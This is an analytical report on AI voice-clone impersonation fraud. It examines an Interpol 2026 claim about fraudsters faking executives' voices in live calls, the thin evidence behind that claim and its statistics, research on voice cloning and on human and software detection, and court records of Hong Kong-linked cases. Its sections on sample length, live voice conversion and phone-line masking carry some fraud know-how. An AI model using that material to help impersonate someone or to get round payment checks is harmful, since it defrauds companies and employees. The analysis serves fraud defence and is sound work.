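# Deepfake executive-voice wire fraud in Asia-Pacific, as reported by Interpol in 2026

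## What Interpol reported and how often the fraud is recorded

Deepfake executive-voice fraud is a payment fraud in which a criminal phones a company employee, uses AI to imitate the voice of the chief executive or finance chief, and gets the employee to send company money to an account the criminal controls. In March 2026 Interpol, the organisation through which police in 196 member countries work together, reported that criminals were doing this to businesses in Asia and the Pacific in live phone calls. The crime is a variation on business email compromise, an older fraud, and most of the terms used to describe it come from that fraud.

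Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which criminals pose as an executive or a supplier, usually by email, to get a company to send money. They may break into a real mailbox, so they can read the correspondence and step in when a large invoice falls due, or write from an address that differs from the real one by a letter. Interpol also calls this CEO fraud, although many cases involve a fake supplier and no chief executive.

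Executive impersonation means posing as a company's senior officer to one of its employees, by any channel and with or without AI. A skilled mimic can do it over the phone, so proof that someone impersonated a finance chief does not establish that they used AI.

A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. A voice clone is synthetic speech that software builds from recordings of a particular person to sound like them. Playing a prepared message in a cloned voice is fairly easy, but Interpol's claim is about conversations, which are harder because the employee may ask something unexpected. For those, criminals can use live voice conversion, software that changes a speaker's voice into someone else's during the call.

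The company sends the money by wire transfer, an electronic payment between bank accounts that is usually hard to reverse once the money has moved on. The payment tends to go to a mule account, a bank account that criminals use to receive stolen money and pass it along, often in the name of a recruited person or a shell company. Specialists call this authorised payment fraud because the employee has the authority to send the payment, so the bank receives a valid instruction. A bank's defences against stolen passwords don't stop this fraud because it doesn't involve a stolen password.

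### One sentence on page 28

Interpol released the second edition of its *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* on 16 March 2026, at the opening of a fraud summit it ran with the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. The assessment covers trends in every region of the world over 2024 and 2025. The claim about executives' voices is one sentence on page 28, in a passage about business email compromise (BEC) in Asia and the Pacific. Interpol writes that in "high-value cases" perpetrators now use deepfake audio to mimic the voices of chief executives or chief financial officers "during real-time phone calls, bypassing traditional verification protocols".

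Interpol does not support the sentence with a specific case, a country, or figures for the number of cases or the money lost. It also does not say how much money makes a case "high-value", or when "now" began.

In the preceding sentence, Interpol describes fraudsters who use spoofed addresses, phishing kits and AI-written personalised messages to pose as executives or trusted partners, and who often get employees to authorise fraudulent wire transfers. The request therefore comes by email, and the phone call apparently helps it past whatever check the company has. Interpol does not say who makes the call. If the employee rings the executive on a number already on file, a cloned voice is useless unless the criminals have also taken over that number. If the criminals ring the employee, they have not bypassed a check in any strong sense, because the employee has accepted a familiar voice in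 place of one. Interpol's description of the call fits both cases, which need different remedies.

Rediff's news report *Interpol Warns of Soaring Financial Fraud Fueled by AI* (2026) merged the two sentences into one, saying that fraudsters have used deepfake audio of executives in real-time calls to authorise fraudulent wire transfers in the Asia-Pacific region. It omitted the limit to high-value cases. The press release that accompanied the assessment (Interpol, 2026) listed AI-enhanced fraud, sextortion, scam centres and terrorist financing among the key findings but did not mention executives' voices.

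The assessment says more about the sale of voice-cloning tools. Interpol reports that sellers on dark-web marketplaces offer "synthetic identity kits" with video avatars and voice clones, and that ten seconds of audio is enough to make a convincing copy. It cites a press release from Group-IB, a cybersecurity company. This is reasonable evidence that the tools are on sale, but not that anyone has used them against a company's finance department in Asia-Pacific. The example of AI-assisted impersonation in Interpol's key findings is the fake kidnapping, in which criminals demand a ransom from a family.

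The assessment gives dollar amounts for two BEC cases, both carried out by email. In the case from the Asia-Pacific chapter, a Singaporean firm wired USD 42.3 million to an account in Timor-Leste in 2024 after a spoofed message from a fake supplier. Police recovered about USD 41 million with the help of I-GRIP, Interpol's mechanism for asking another country to stop or freeze a payment. In the other, a workers' union in Massachusetts lost USD 6.4 million in 2023 to an email sent in the name of its investment manager. Interpol mentions no synthetic voice in either of these high-value frauds.

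### Where the footnote leads

The BEC passage ends with a marker for note 40, but the assessment's notes stop at 37. Note 35 appears at the foot of the same page, but no marker on that page refers to it. Most likely, someone removed or renumbered notes late in production and the marker kept its old number. A marker for note 35 also appears out of sequence in the chapter on the Americas, between 31 and 32, which suggests that the numbering went wrong in more than one place. Interpol warns at the front of the document that it has not been formally edited.

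If note 35 is the right one, the source is an earlier Interpol publication, the *Asia and South Pacific Cyberthreat Assessment Report*, which came out in August 2024 and mostly describes events of 2023. Much of the BEC passage could rest on it. The report describes how criminals take over or imitate the email accounts of executives and vendors, and how Microsoft had seen them buying ready-made BEC campaigns, including templates and hosting, from online platforms. It also discusses AI, but only in connection with writing. It cites a security website's figure that a good phishing email used to take a criminal an average of 16 hours and now takes five minutes, and police in the region said they had seen AI-written phishing emails.

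The 2024 report, the best candidate for a source, does not mention deepfakes, fake audio or voice cloning. It backs up the sentences around the claim but leaves the claim itself without published support.

The sentence could still be true. Interpol drew on published work and on information from member countries, private companies and its own databases, and some of those contributors may well have had actual cases in mind. Police rarely publish such files while an investigation is open. The sentence is best read as Interpol's judgement that these calls happen, which it is well placed to hear about. It gives no indication of how often they happen, and outsiders cannot check it.

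### The two large numbers

Rediff's story says that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. That figure is unrelated to the phone calls using executives' voices, though a reader could easily connect the two because the story mentions the voices shortly afterward.

The 4.5 figure comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Interpol credits Chainalysis in a footnote to the assessment, but stated the figure as a finding in the press release without naming the source. Chainalysis could calculate it because cryptocurrency payments appear on public ledgers. According to Investment Executive, it took known scammers and identified those whose ledger payments showed that they had bought AI tools. It then compared average takings, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* puts at USD 3.2 million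 for operations linked to a seller of AI tools and USD 719,000 for those without a link, a ratio of 4.45.

Interpol's use of this comparison has several problems. One is that "profitable" is the wrong word, because it compares revenue without subtracting what the scammers spent on tools, staff or laundering.

The comparison also can't show how much of the difference arises because AI makes scams more profitable and how much because profitable scams buy more AI tools. An operation that already earns millions can afford more software, and it leaves more payments on the ledger for Chainalysis to find. A scammer who used a free tool, or paid for one by card, is counted as not using AI. AI probably gives scammers some advantage, but its size could be well above or well below 4.5.

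These are also cryptocurrency scams, a category that Chainalysis estimates at USD 17 billion for 2025. A bank wire from a company in Hong Kong to a mule account is not recorded on a public ledger. Burns Koven (2026), testifying for Chainalysis before the US Senate's committee on aging, promoted the technology by saying that traditional ways of moving money lack this degree of transparency. Even the people who invented the method therefore cannot simply repeat it for wire fraud.

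The number looks even less suitable given how often these scams receive transfers. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that operations with AI links received 35.1 transfers a day, against 3.89 for the rest. That is nine times the transfers for four and a half times the revenue. If both kinds of operation ran for about the same length of time, the typical transfer to an AI-linked scam was only half as large. This evidence links AI to scams that collect many modest payments, whereas a criminal who imitates a finance chief wants a few payments from one employee, each as large as possible.

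Interpol also presents USD 442 billion as an estimate of worldwide losses to financial fraud "in 2025 alone". The figure comes from the *Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025) by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against consumer scams. The Alliance surveyed 46,000 adults online in 42 markets, asked how much they had lost to scams in the previous twelve months, including any money they later recovered, and estimated a world total from the answers. Those twelve months cannot be the calendar year 2025, because Interpol consulted the report on 10 October 2025.

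The people in the survey described their own losses from goods that never arrived, bogus investments and unexpected "winnings". Among those who had lost anything, Austrians had the highest average loss, at USD 2,885. The survey would not count a company's loss of USD 25 million to wire fraud, because the accounts clerk who sent the money would correctly report no personal loss.

The estimate also varies greatly from year to year. The Alliance's 2024 report put losses at USD 1.03 trillion, based on 58,329 respondents (European Business Magazine, *Global Anti-Scam Alliance and Feedzai Unveil 2024 Global State of Scams Report*, 2024). Taken at face value, the estimates imply that worldwide losses fell by 57% in a year, while Interpol describes fraud as growing everywhere during that period. In *Measuring What Matters*, the Alliance has since promised stricter quality checks and clearer loss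 calculations for its 2026 reports, and said it wanted the most defensible number rather than the highest.

### Is Asia-Pacific hit harder?

BEC was the type of fraud that member countries worldwide most often brought to Interpol, through operations and requests for help, and most of those reports came from Asia-Pacific and Europe. This offers some support for the view that the fraud is common in Asia-Pacific. Neither these reports nor the placement of the sentence about voices in the Asia-Pacific chapter shows that the region suffers from it more than others do. Interpol does not split the total between the two regions, or say how much of it reflects more fraud and how much reflects police forces that are better at asking for help.

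The other regional indicators point towards Europe. Interpol counted the fraud-related notices and diffusions that members issued (alerts and requests that police send one another through its network, for instance to find a suspect abroad). It also asked members to rate their risk from fraud over the next three to five years.

| Region | Rise in fraud-related notices and diffusions, 2024 to 2025 | Members' rating of overall fraud risk |
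|---|---|---|
| Europe | 69% | High |
| Africa | 60% | High |
| Asia and the Pacific | 47% | Moderate |
| Americas and the Caribbean | 40% | Moderate |
| Middle East and North Africa | 17% | Moderate |
| World | 54% | High |

Asia-Pacific is below the world average on the first measure and in the lower group on the second. European countries also issued more of the alerts, 38% of the total against Asia-Pacific's 28%. None of these figures is specific to BEC or voice cloning, and police may issue an alert a year or more after the crime. Interpol's analysts were more pessimistic than the region's governments. They call financial fraud a high-level threat there because so many capable criminal groups operate from Southeast and South Asia. Still, the table doesn't support the claim that fraud using cloned executive voices especially targets Asian companies.

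The lack of any mention of deepfake voice calls in the other chapters is also weak evidence that they don't happen in those regions. Interpol writes that BEC in Africa has moved from simple spoofing to multi-stage attacks that use AI, and that European gangs study a company's hierarchy and communication style before making contact. Fraudsters who prepare this carefully could add a deepfake voice call. Different analysts may also have written the chapters from different material, and some may have thought the technique too familiar to mention.

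Three months later, Interpol published a longer study, the *Asia and South Pacific Cyber Threat Assessment Report 2025/2026* (2026), based on a survey of 18 member countries, company data and case studies. Unlike the March publication, it cites specific cases. Its timeline of major AI-driven incidents includes an employee of a multinational firm in Hong Kong who transferred USD 25 million in early 2024 and a finance director in Singapore who nearly lost more than USD 499,000 in March 2025. Both victims joined a video meeting with what looked like senior colleagues, whereas Interpol's earlier publication described a voice on the telephone.

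The timeline's remaining entries concern sexual deepfakes of students and teachers in South Korea and romance scams run from Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. The closest match to the March claim in the regional report is a general remark that AI can study a person's style of communication and produce persuasive emails, texts "and even voice clones", for which Interpol cites an explainer on a security company's website. Phone cases might be missing because the study (Interpol, 2026), published on 17 June 2026, covers only January 2024 to March 2025. Any case from the last nine months of 2025 would appear in the global assessment instead, but Interpol has not pointed to such a case in either document.

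Discussion of deepfakes on criminal forums and Telegram channels popular with Southeast Asian offenders rose by 600% between February and June 2024, according to a UN study cited in Interpol's regional report. This figure needs care because Interpol gives no starting level, and forum discussion includes advertising, boasting and questions about whether deepfakes work.

### What the official counts include

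Police in the 18 countries also ranked types of cybercrime by the number of cases reported to them. Online scams and phishing came first, then malware that steals banking details, then ransomware. "Misinformation, manipulation, and deepfake-related crimes" came fourth and BEC fifth.

The fourth place does not show that deepfake fraud has overtaken ordinary BEC, because the category also includes political disinformation, defamation and sexual images. South Korea alone reported more than 800 cases of pornographic deepfakes in the 2024 surge. Even when members told Interpol about deepfakes of business executives, the example was often a fake video advertisement in which a famous businessman recommends an investment to the public. That kind of fraud does not involve ordering an employee to send company money.

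Interpol's operational figures are similarly broad. Its financial crime centre supported more than 1,500 fraud cases over 2024 and 2025, with USD 1.1 billion in reported losses. At an average of roughly USD 730,000 a case, this caseload ought to include company wire fraud, but Interpol publishes no breakdown by type of fraud or by whether the criminals used AI. It also publishes no breakdown of the requests handled through its I-GRIP mechanism, which numbered more than 1,000 in each of the two years.

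The national totals that Interpol quotes are broader still, covering many kinds of fraud. Singapore's police estimated losses of about USD 721 million in 2025, somewhat less than the year before. The FBI's complaint centre recorded USD 16.6 billion in the United States in 2024, up from nearly USD 4 billion in 2020. Interpol also reports that BEC losses in North America run into billions of dollars a year, which indicates the scale of the older crime that the voice version builds on.

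Interpol also cites a 2025 World Economic Forum poll of business leaders, in which 77% of respondents reported a rise in fraud over the previous year and 73% said that cyber-enabled fraud had hit them or someone in their network. Because the second figure covers each respondent's whole network, a fairly small number of frauds can produce many positive answers.

Interpol (2026) announced in August that AI was enabling 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa, drawing on a report that used survey data from 36 countries there. The figure covers every use of AI, including drafting emails, so it would be little help in measuring deepfake voice fraud. There is no equivalent figure for Asia-Pacific, even one that broad.

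### Why the true number is unknown

Suppose an accounts manager gets an email that appears to be from the chief executive about a confidential acquisition, then a call in the chief executive's voice, and sends the money. Interpol's definitions make this business email compromise (BEC), because criminals impersonated an executive to get an employee to transfer funds. It also fits "vishing", or phishing by voice, and impersonation fraud, which Interpol defines as posing as someone with whom the victim has a real relationship. Interpol listed voice phishing and BEC as separate targets of a joint operation it organised against online crime in 2025. In the regional survey, the same event could have been recorded as BEC or as deepfake-related crime, depending on who filled in the form. Two police forces with identical cases could therefore report quite different numbers.

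Interpol writes that a significant share of fraud goes unreported, and the Global Anti-Scam Alliance found that 27% of adults had never reported a scam they came across, most often because they did not know whom to tell. Companies know whom to tell, but they may keep quiet because clients might worry about their own money, or because an executive would rather write off the loss than make it public. A firm that stopped the payment in time has even less reason to call the police, so failed attempts, which would be the best evidence of how common these calls are, probably go unrecorded more often than successful ones.

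Someone then has to establish that the voice was synthetic. Emails remain on servers and wire transfers in bank records, but an ordinary phone call leaves only its time, a number the caller may have faked, and the employee's memory that the caller sounded like the boss. The employee could have heard a voice clone, a human mimic, or simply a stranger on a bad line after an email had said to expect the chief executive. Without a recording, investigators have no voice to examine. Police who took part in Interpol's regional survey also complained of gaps in their specialised forensic tools and technical capacity.

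Police records can both undercount and overcount deepfake voice fraud. Some calls with cloned voices are presumably recorded as plain email fraud because investigators had emails to work with and never asked about the phone. Other cases may be wrongly attributed to deepfakes, since an employee who has just sent away several million dollars has a strong reason to remember the voice as perfect, and blaming a deepfake is less embarrassing for the employer than admitting that it skipped the second signature. Even when a recording exists, detectives tracing money through mule accounts may decide it isn't worth scarce laboratory time, since the payment was fraudulent whether or not the voice was cloned.

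## How voices are cloned and whether people or software can tell

An employee who took a fraudulent call can usually offer investigators only a memory of the voice. How useful that memory is depends on how convincing a cloned voice can be.

Cloning software separates what someone says from who says it. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, describes the common design. One component turns a sample of the target's speech into a list of numbers that describes the voice. Another represents the words and sounds of the new sentence, with as little trace of any speaker as possible. A final component combines the two into audio. The software's developers have already trained it on other people's speech, 50,000 hours of it in two of the systems King examines, so it needs only a short sample from the target to show which of many possible voices to produce.

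The new sentence can come from typed text (text-to-speech) or from another person's speech (voice conversion). Voice conversion does not fully remove the original speaker's voice. In *Expose Your Disguise*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the remaining traces to match converted recordings to the people who had really spoken, with up to 91% accuracy across seven conversion methods. This could help detectives, but they would need a recording of the call and a sample of the suspect's own voice.

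### Messages, recordings and live calls

The simplest use of a cloned voice is a voice message. The criminal writes a script, generates the audio and sends it to the employee. Playing a recording in a meeting is more impressive because the executive seems to be present, but neither kind of recording can answer a question, such as which subsidiary the money is for. In a meeting, the criminals therefore have to discourage questions or end the meeting early.

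Live voice conversion removes that weakness because the criminal hears the question and answers it, and the software changes only the voice.

Text-to-speech is probably more suitable for live fraud now than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They call it unsuitable because it has to wait for the text and sounds flatter, but a chatbot can write replies for a synthetic voice to speak. The phone company O2 has released an AI agent that does this to waste telephone scammers' time. Of the three uses described here, though, only live conversion lets a human caller answer.

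Live voice conversion adds only a short delay. King lists systems with delays of 24, 50 and 71 thousandths of a second, and considers 50 low enough for conversation. These laboratory figures cover only the conversion, and a phone network adds its own delay. Even so, an employee is unlikely to hear a telltale pause before each answer.

Live software has to start producing a sentence before the caller has finished saying it, so it works with almost no information about what comes next. According to King, such systems copy the caller's rhythm with little or no change and can adjust pitch only in simple ways. A criminal who talks fast will still talk fast in the finance chief's voice. The caller therefore has to imitate the finance chief's way of speaking, much as a human mimic would.

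The effect of a phone line on a cloned voice is less clear. In a 2009 test at an annual speech-synthesis competition, a simulated telephone line reduced the intelligibility of synthetic speech more than that of natural speech. Synthetic speech was far cruder then, so the result may not hold for current clones. On balance, a phone line probably helps the criminal, because it removes some of the acoustic detail that might give a clone away and lets listeners blame the connection for anything that sounds odd.

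### Is ten seconds enough?

Interpol's figure of ten seconds of audio came from Group-IB. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* repeated the figure for "voice and video clones", although audio contains no image of a face. Speech researchers have measured how a cloned voice's likeness to the original changes with the length of the sample.

In *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (2018), listeners scored how much cloned voices sounded like the real speaker. Clones made from one second of speech averaged 2.85 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for two seconds, 3.31 for three and 3.18 for ten. The 2018 software needed only a few seconds of speech to produce its best clones, but even those did not sound very close to the real speaker.

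In newer systems, likeness also levels off as samples get longer. In *The ISCSLP 2024 Conversational Voice Clone (CoVoC) Challenge* (2024), a competition between research teams, likeness rose most noticeably between samples of under five seconds and samples of five to ten seconds. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) reports that likeness levels off at about four seconds and drops sharply below two.

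These curves show where extra audio stops helping, but not whether the clone would fool anyone. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) provides better evidence on that, from a listening experiment with clones of 220 people, each made from two short recordings. The paper doesn't give the combined length of the two recordings, but the clips in the study averaged 5.4 seconds, so it was probably close to ten seconds. Listeners took the clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. On this evidence, Group-IB's figure is reasonable.

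Ten seconds of speech seems to be enough to clone the sound of a voice, but it is too short to capture the pace, pauses and emphasis by which people also recognise a colleague. *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared clones made from ten seconds and from ten minutes of speech. With the longer sample, a software measure of vocal likeness rose only from 0.56 to 0.57 in Chinese and from 0.77 to 0.78 in English. Listeners' ratings of the manner of speaking, out of 5, rose from 2.9 to 3.5 in Chinese and from 3.1 to 3.5 in English.

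The ten-minute system also had extra training, so sample length doesn't explain the whole gain. But the pattern was similar when Chen and colleagues used one system and varied only the sample length. Vocal likeness stayed roughly flat from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, while most measures of manner improved up to about ten minutes.

Voices are also harder to clone when the speaker has certain accents or the clone must speak another language. King notes that a prominent system that works from three seconds of speech could not reproduce Scottish accents. In the 2026 work on audio-video models, a software measure of likeness fell slightly, by about 0.05, when the clone spoke a different language from the sample. An executive whose public recordings are all in English would therefore be slightly harder to imitate in Cantonese.

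If an executive has hours of interviews online, criminals can get a ten-minute voice sample as readily as a ten-second one. The longer sample makes little difference in a live call, because the manner of speaking is the criminal's own.

### What listeners can tell

A cloned voice can sound like the finance chief but have a synthetic, metallic edge, or it can sound human but like somebody else. Barrington and colleagues tested likeness and naturalness separately, with different listeners.

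In a test of voice identity, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. They were not told that some voices were artificial. The median listener said "same person" for 100% of pairs with two real clips of one speaker, 83% of pairs that matched a speaker with their clone, and 11% of pairs from different people chosen for their similar voices.

To test naturalness, another 300 people heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

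Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners were even worse at telling clones from real voices. Two of their three experiments, each with 50 British listeners, included clones. Listeners could not distinguish the clones from real voices in one, and barely could in the other. The conditions favoured the clones, because each was made from about four minutes of source audio, more than twenty times Group-IB's ten seconds, and the researchers removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every clip, including the real ones. Some of those sounds may be useful clues, since the six clips that every listener in Barrington's naturalness test got right were all real and contained mouth clicks, background noise and "ums".

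*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the largest of these studies, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people in an online game that used fakes from 138 speech systems.

| Experiment | Listeners | Fakes judged human | Real voices judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, naturalness test | 300 | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | 58% | 62% |
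| Lavan and colleagues, with invented AI voices added | 50 | 70% | 72% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 29% | 64% |

The players in the online game seem to have done best at spotting fakes, but many of the fakes they heard came from older kinds of system. On fakes from commercial services, which a criminal could buy, they were right only 61% of the time, almost exactly the rate Barrington and colleagues found.

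Müller and Choong give more weight to the last column. Players recognised 64% of the real clips, down from 73% in a 2021 version of the game, while their accuracy on fakes hardly changed. They conclude that people have grown more suspicious of genuine speech. Müller also works for a company that sells synthetic speech, though the finding does not obviously help that company. A more serious problem is that some of the real clips in the newer game came from collections published after 2021, so the players were not judging the same recordings. Context also strongly affects whether listeners accept a real voice as human. Lavan and colleagues' listeners accepted 81% of the real voices when the alternatives were invented AI voices, and 62% of the same recordings when the alternatives were clones.

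Training does little to help people detect fake voices. In an earlier experiment with English and Mandarin speech, summarised in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), listeners caught about 73% of fakes in either language, and hearing examples first made only a slight difference. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fakes but did not make their answers more accurate. Müller and Choong found that accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% among people who had played more than 15, but most people had stopped playing by the later rounds, and those who stayed may have been better at it to begin with.

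Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions, because listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, although neither length nor scripting had a statistically significant effect when the researchers considered both together. The advice may not carry over to live voice conversion. The clones in the study were made with text-to-speech software reading transcripts of spontaneous answers, which artificial delivery is likely to make sound unnatural, whereas in live conversion a real person produces the hesitations. An open-ended question might still expose a caller who doesn't know the answer.

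None of this research reproduces an accounts manager's situation. Listeners in the Barrington and Lavan experiments didn't know the speakers, and an employee who talks to the finance chief every week might notice things a stranger would miss. But the listeners only had to listen, while an accounts manager is also thinking about a payment, and in the naturalness tests they knew that some voices were fake. The identity test is probably the closest match because its listeners had no reason to suspect AI, and the clones did well in it.

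### How well detectors work

A detector is software that scores how likely a recording is to be synthetic and raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine speech, so researchers often quote the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine recordings flagged. King writes that every detector will flag some genuine speech, and that the hardest fakes to catch come from a method the detector's developers have never seen.

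Detection software has performed much worse on recordings from real use than in the laboratory. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time on the clips their players struggled with. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested three freely available detectors on 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024, mostly from social media. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, all three had scored 0.99 or better on their original test data, but they scored 0.43, 0.53 and 0.58 on the new recordings.

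The best commercial audio detector did much better, with 89% accuracy, and caught 84% of the fakes. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are somewhat inflated, because commercial detectors helped determine which clips counted as fake. When the researchers couldn't trace a clip to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. They needed this rule because they could not otherwise tell AI speech from a skilled human impersonator, a problem police also face with phone calls. Detectors that they retrained on part of the collection were 7 percentage points less accurate on speech in languages other than English and 18 points less accurate on clips with music.

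Phone calls differ from social media clips because they add compression. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) tested simple detectors on speech under seven transmission conditions. With compression, one detector's equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5%. The rate for a version that used only the four acoustic features that best separated real speech from fake started higher but rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%, so the two ended up about level.

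Compression can also cause detectors to mistake genuine callers for fakes. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that some newer, AI-based forms of compression reduced detectors' accuracy mainly by causing them to misjudge real speech. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that a detector that treats traces of compression as a sign of fakery may flag an ordinary voice message.

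In the test most relevant to a finance department, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026, *RTCFake*) sent real and synthetic speech through seven meeting and messaging services and recorded the output. A detector they trained on clean audio had an equal error rate of 5.4% on clean audio and 13.8% after transmission, ranging from 7% to 20% depending on the service. When they trained the same detector on existing public collections instead, the average rate after transmission was between 34% and 49%, where 50% is no better than chance. Training on matched pairs of clean and transmitted speech reduced the rate to 6.8%.

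Even this is not quite a test of live conversion, because Xue and colleagues played finished recordings through the services, and their overall rates combine three voice-conversion systems with seven text-to-speech systems. A detector on a live call also has to work quickly. *Defense Against Synthetic Speech* (2026), which deals with live conversion, points out that a verdict after minutes of analysis may help an investigation but comes too late to protect the person on the phone. The detector therefore has to use short stretches of speech, which contain less evidence.

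### One fake in 10,000 calls

Suppose a finance department takes 10,000 genuine calls and one fake call in a year, or about 40 calls each working day. Its detector always catches the fake and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, much better than the rates above for transmitted speech.

- False alarms: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100
- True alarms: 1
- Chance that any given alarm is real: 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%

Fake calls are so rare that 100 of the 101 alarms are false, even though the detector correctly clears 99% of genuine calls. Nobody knows how common fake calls are, but if there were ten instead of one, 100 of the 110 alarms would still be false.

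A more realistic detector, with the 13.8% equal error rate that Xue and colleagues measured after transmission, would give the department about 1,380 false alarms a year, more than five every working day, and would still have a 14% chance of missing the fake. Raising the threshold to cut false alarms back to 1% would let more fakes through.

How useful an alarm is depends on how staff respond to it. A hundred false alarms a year is about two a week. If staff respond to each one with a ten-minute check with the supposed caller, the checks take about 17 hours a year, which is easily manageable for a company that moves millions. But if they freeze a payment for a day or accuse the chief executive of being an impostor each time, the department will soon switch the detector off. Staff may also get used to false alarms and ignore a real one.

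The detector raises fewer false alarms if the department runs it only on calls that ask for money or a change of account details. If 200 of the 10,000 genuine calls do, there are two false alarms and one real one, so staff would have good reason to take an alarm very seriously. But staff could also do without the detector and call every one of those callers back on a number already on file. At five minutes each, that also takes about 17 hours a year.

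## Two Hong Kong cases in which only a voice was imitated, 2020 and 2025

Two frauds with a Hong Kong connection resemble the one Interpol described, because the victims heard an imitated voice but saw no face. A branch manager transferred about US$35 million of company money after a phone call in January 2020. In 2025, a merchant lost about HK$145 million (roughly US$18.6 million) after receiving voice messages on WhatsApp. Investigators attributed the voice to AI in both cases but published no analysis of the audio.

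### The call of 15 January 2020

The first case became public through a request for bank records. The Dubai Public Prosecution Office was investigating money laundering and wanted information about two accounts at a bank in the United States. In October 2021, US government lawyers asked a federal court in Washington for the power to collect it, and Forbes found their application. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Application of the United States for an Order for a Commissioner's Appointment* (2021) describes the fraud in one paragraph and attributes the description to the Emirati authorities.

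According to that paragraph, a company's branch manager took a call on 15 January 2020 from someone who claimed to be phoning from headquarters and sounded like the company's director. The caller said the company was about to buy another business and had authorised a lawyer to coordinate the purchase. Emails that appeared to come from the director backed this up. The supposed lawyer then emailed the manager, supplied a letter of authorisation from the director, and asked the manager to send US$35 million to several accounts. The manager followed the instructions.

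The US lawyers attribute the payment to all of these communications together. The voice made the first call believable, while the emails and the letter gave the manager written authority for the transfers. The lawyers do not mention any attempt to call the director back. Since the criminals had placed the call themselves, calling the director on a number already on file would probably have stopped the fraud.

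The branch was probably in Hong Kong, but the only source for this is a Forbes article, which does not say where the information came from. The application gives no location for the branch. Forbes corrected its article in May 2023 after the UAE's foreign ministry told the magazine that the victim was a Japanese business, and the correction note does not mention Hong Kong. An Emirati official's remark to Forbes about incidents "happening outside the U.A.E." is consistent with a Hong Kong location.

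Several other accounts mistook the company's branch manager for a banker. Gizmodo's *Bank Robbers in the Middle East Reportedly 'Cloned' Someone's Voice* reported a theft from a UAE bank, and the AI Incident Database's *Centennial Bank* page lists the victim as a "Hong Kong Bank Manager". Commsrisk's *Cloned Voice of Company Director Used for $35mn Bank Theft* reported that the criminals phoned the company's banker, although it also quotes the US lawyers' paragraph in full. The manager in the application worked for the company that lost the money, so this was authorised payment fraud rather than a case of a bank failing to identify its customer and releasing money to an impostor.

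The Emirati authorities counted at least 17 defendants, not all of them identified, and traced the money through numerous accounts in several countries. Only the American part of the trail is public. On 22 January, a week after the call, two of the defendants sent US$199,987.75 and US$215,985.75 to the two US accounts, a total of about US$416,000, or 1.2% of the loss. The US lawyers applied for the records 21 months later and did not say in the application whether any money was left.

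### One sentence about "deep voice"

The only evidence that AI produced the director's voice is one sentence, in which the US lawyers write that the Emirati investigation "revealed" the use of "deep voice" technology. They do not mention a recording, a laboratory test, a confession or software on a suspect's computer. They do not explain the term, which could mean live voice conversion or a prepared message played over the phone. They also do not say whether the manager asked any questions.

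The US lawyers had little reason to look into this. To get the order, they had to show that a foreign authority had properly requested evidence, and laundering the money was a crime whoever had spoken on the phone. They applied without notifying any other party, so nobody was there to dispute the facts. Emirati investigators may well have had better evidence than they shared.

The technology of the time leaves some doubt that the voice was cloned, and a human mimic was a serious alternative. Even the best clones in the 2018 experiment, which used short samples, did not sound very close to the real speaker. Criminals with long recordings of the director might have done better, and a phone line would have hidden some flaws. But Forbes knew of only one earlier fraud that had allegedly used such tools, an attempt to steal US$240,000 through a British energy firm in 2019.

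### The same script with no mention of AI

Criminals had used almost the same story against another Japanese company four months earlier. The details are in the Hong Kong Court of First Instance's *Nikkei America, Inc. And Another v Jialong Trade Ltd And Others* (2020), a civil case in which the American arm of the publisher Nikkei tried to recover its money from five companies with Hong Kong bank accounts.

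Between 23 and 26 September 2019, a vice president of Nikkei America took several calls from an impostor claiming to be the president of its Japanese parent company. The impostor described a confidential acquisition and gave the vice president a lawyer's email address. Someone at that address posed as a lawyer at a real US firm and sent payment instructions and a power of attorney supposedly signed by the president.

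The first nine payments add up to about US$20.7 million. Five were just under US$2 million or US$3 million, perhaps to stay below an approval limit.

The judge's account of the calls mentions an impostor but not AI. This is only weak evidence that a person imitated the voice without AI. The judge relied on Nikkei's written claim, which the defendants had not answered, and Nikkei's right to the money did not depend on how the impostor produced the voice.

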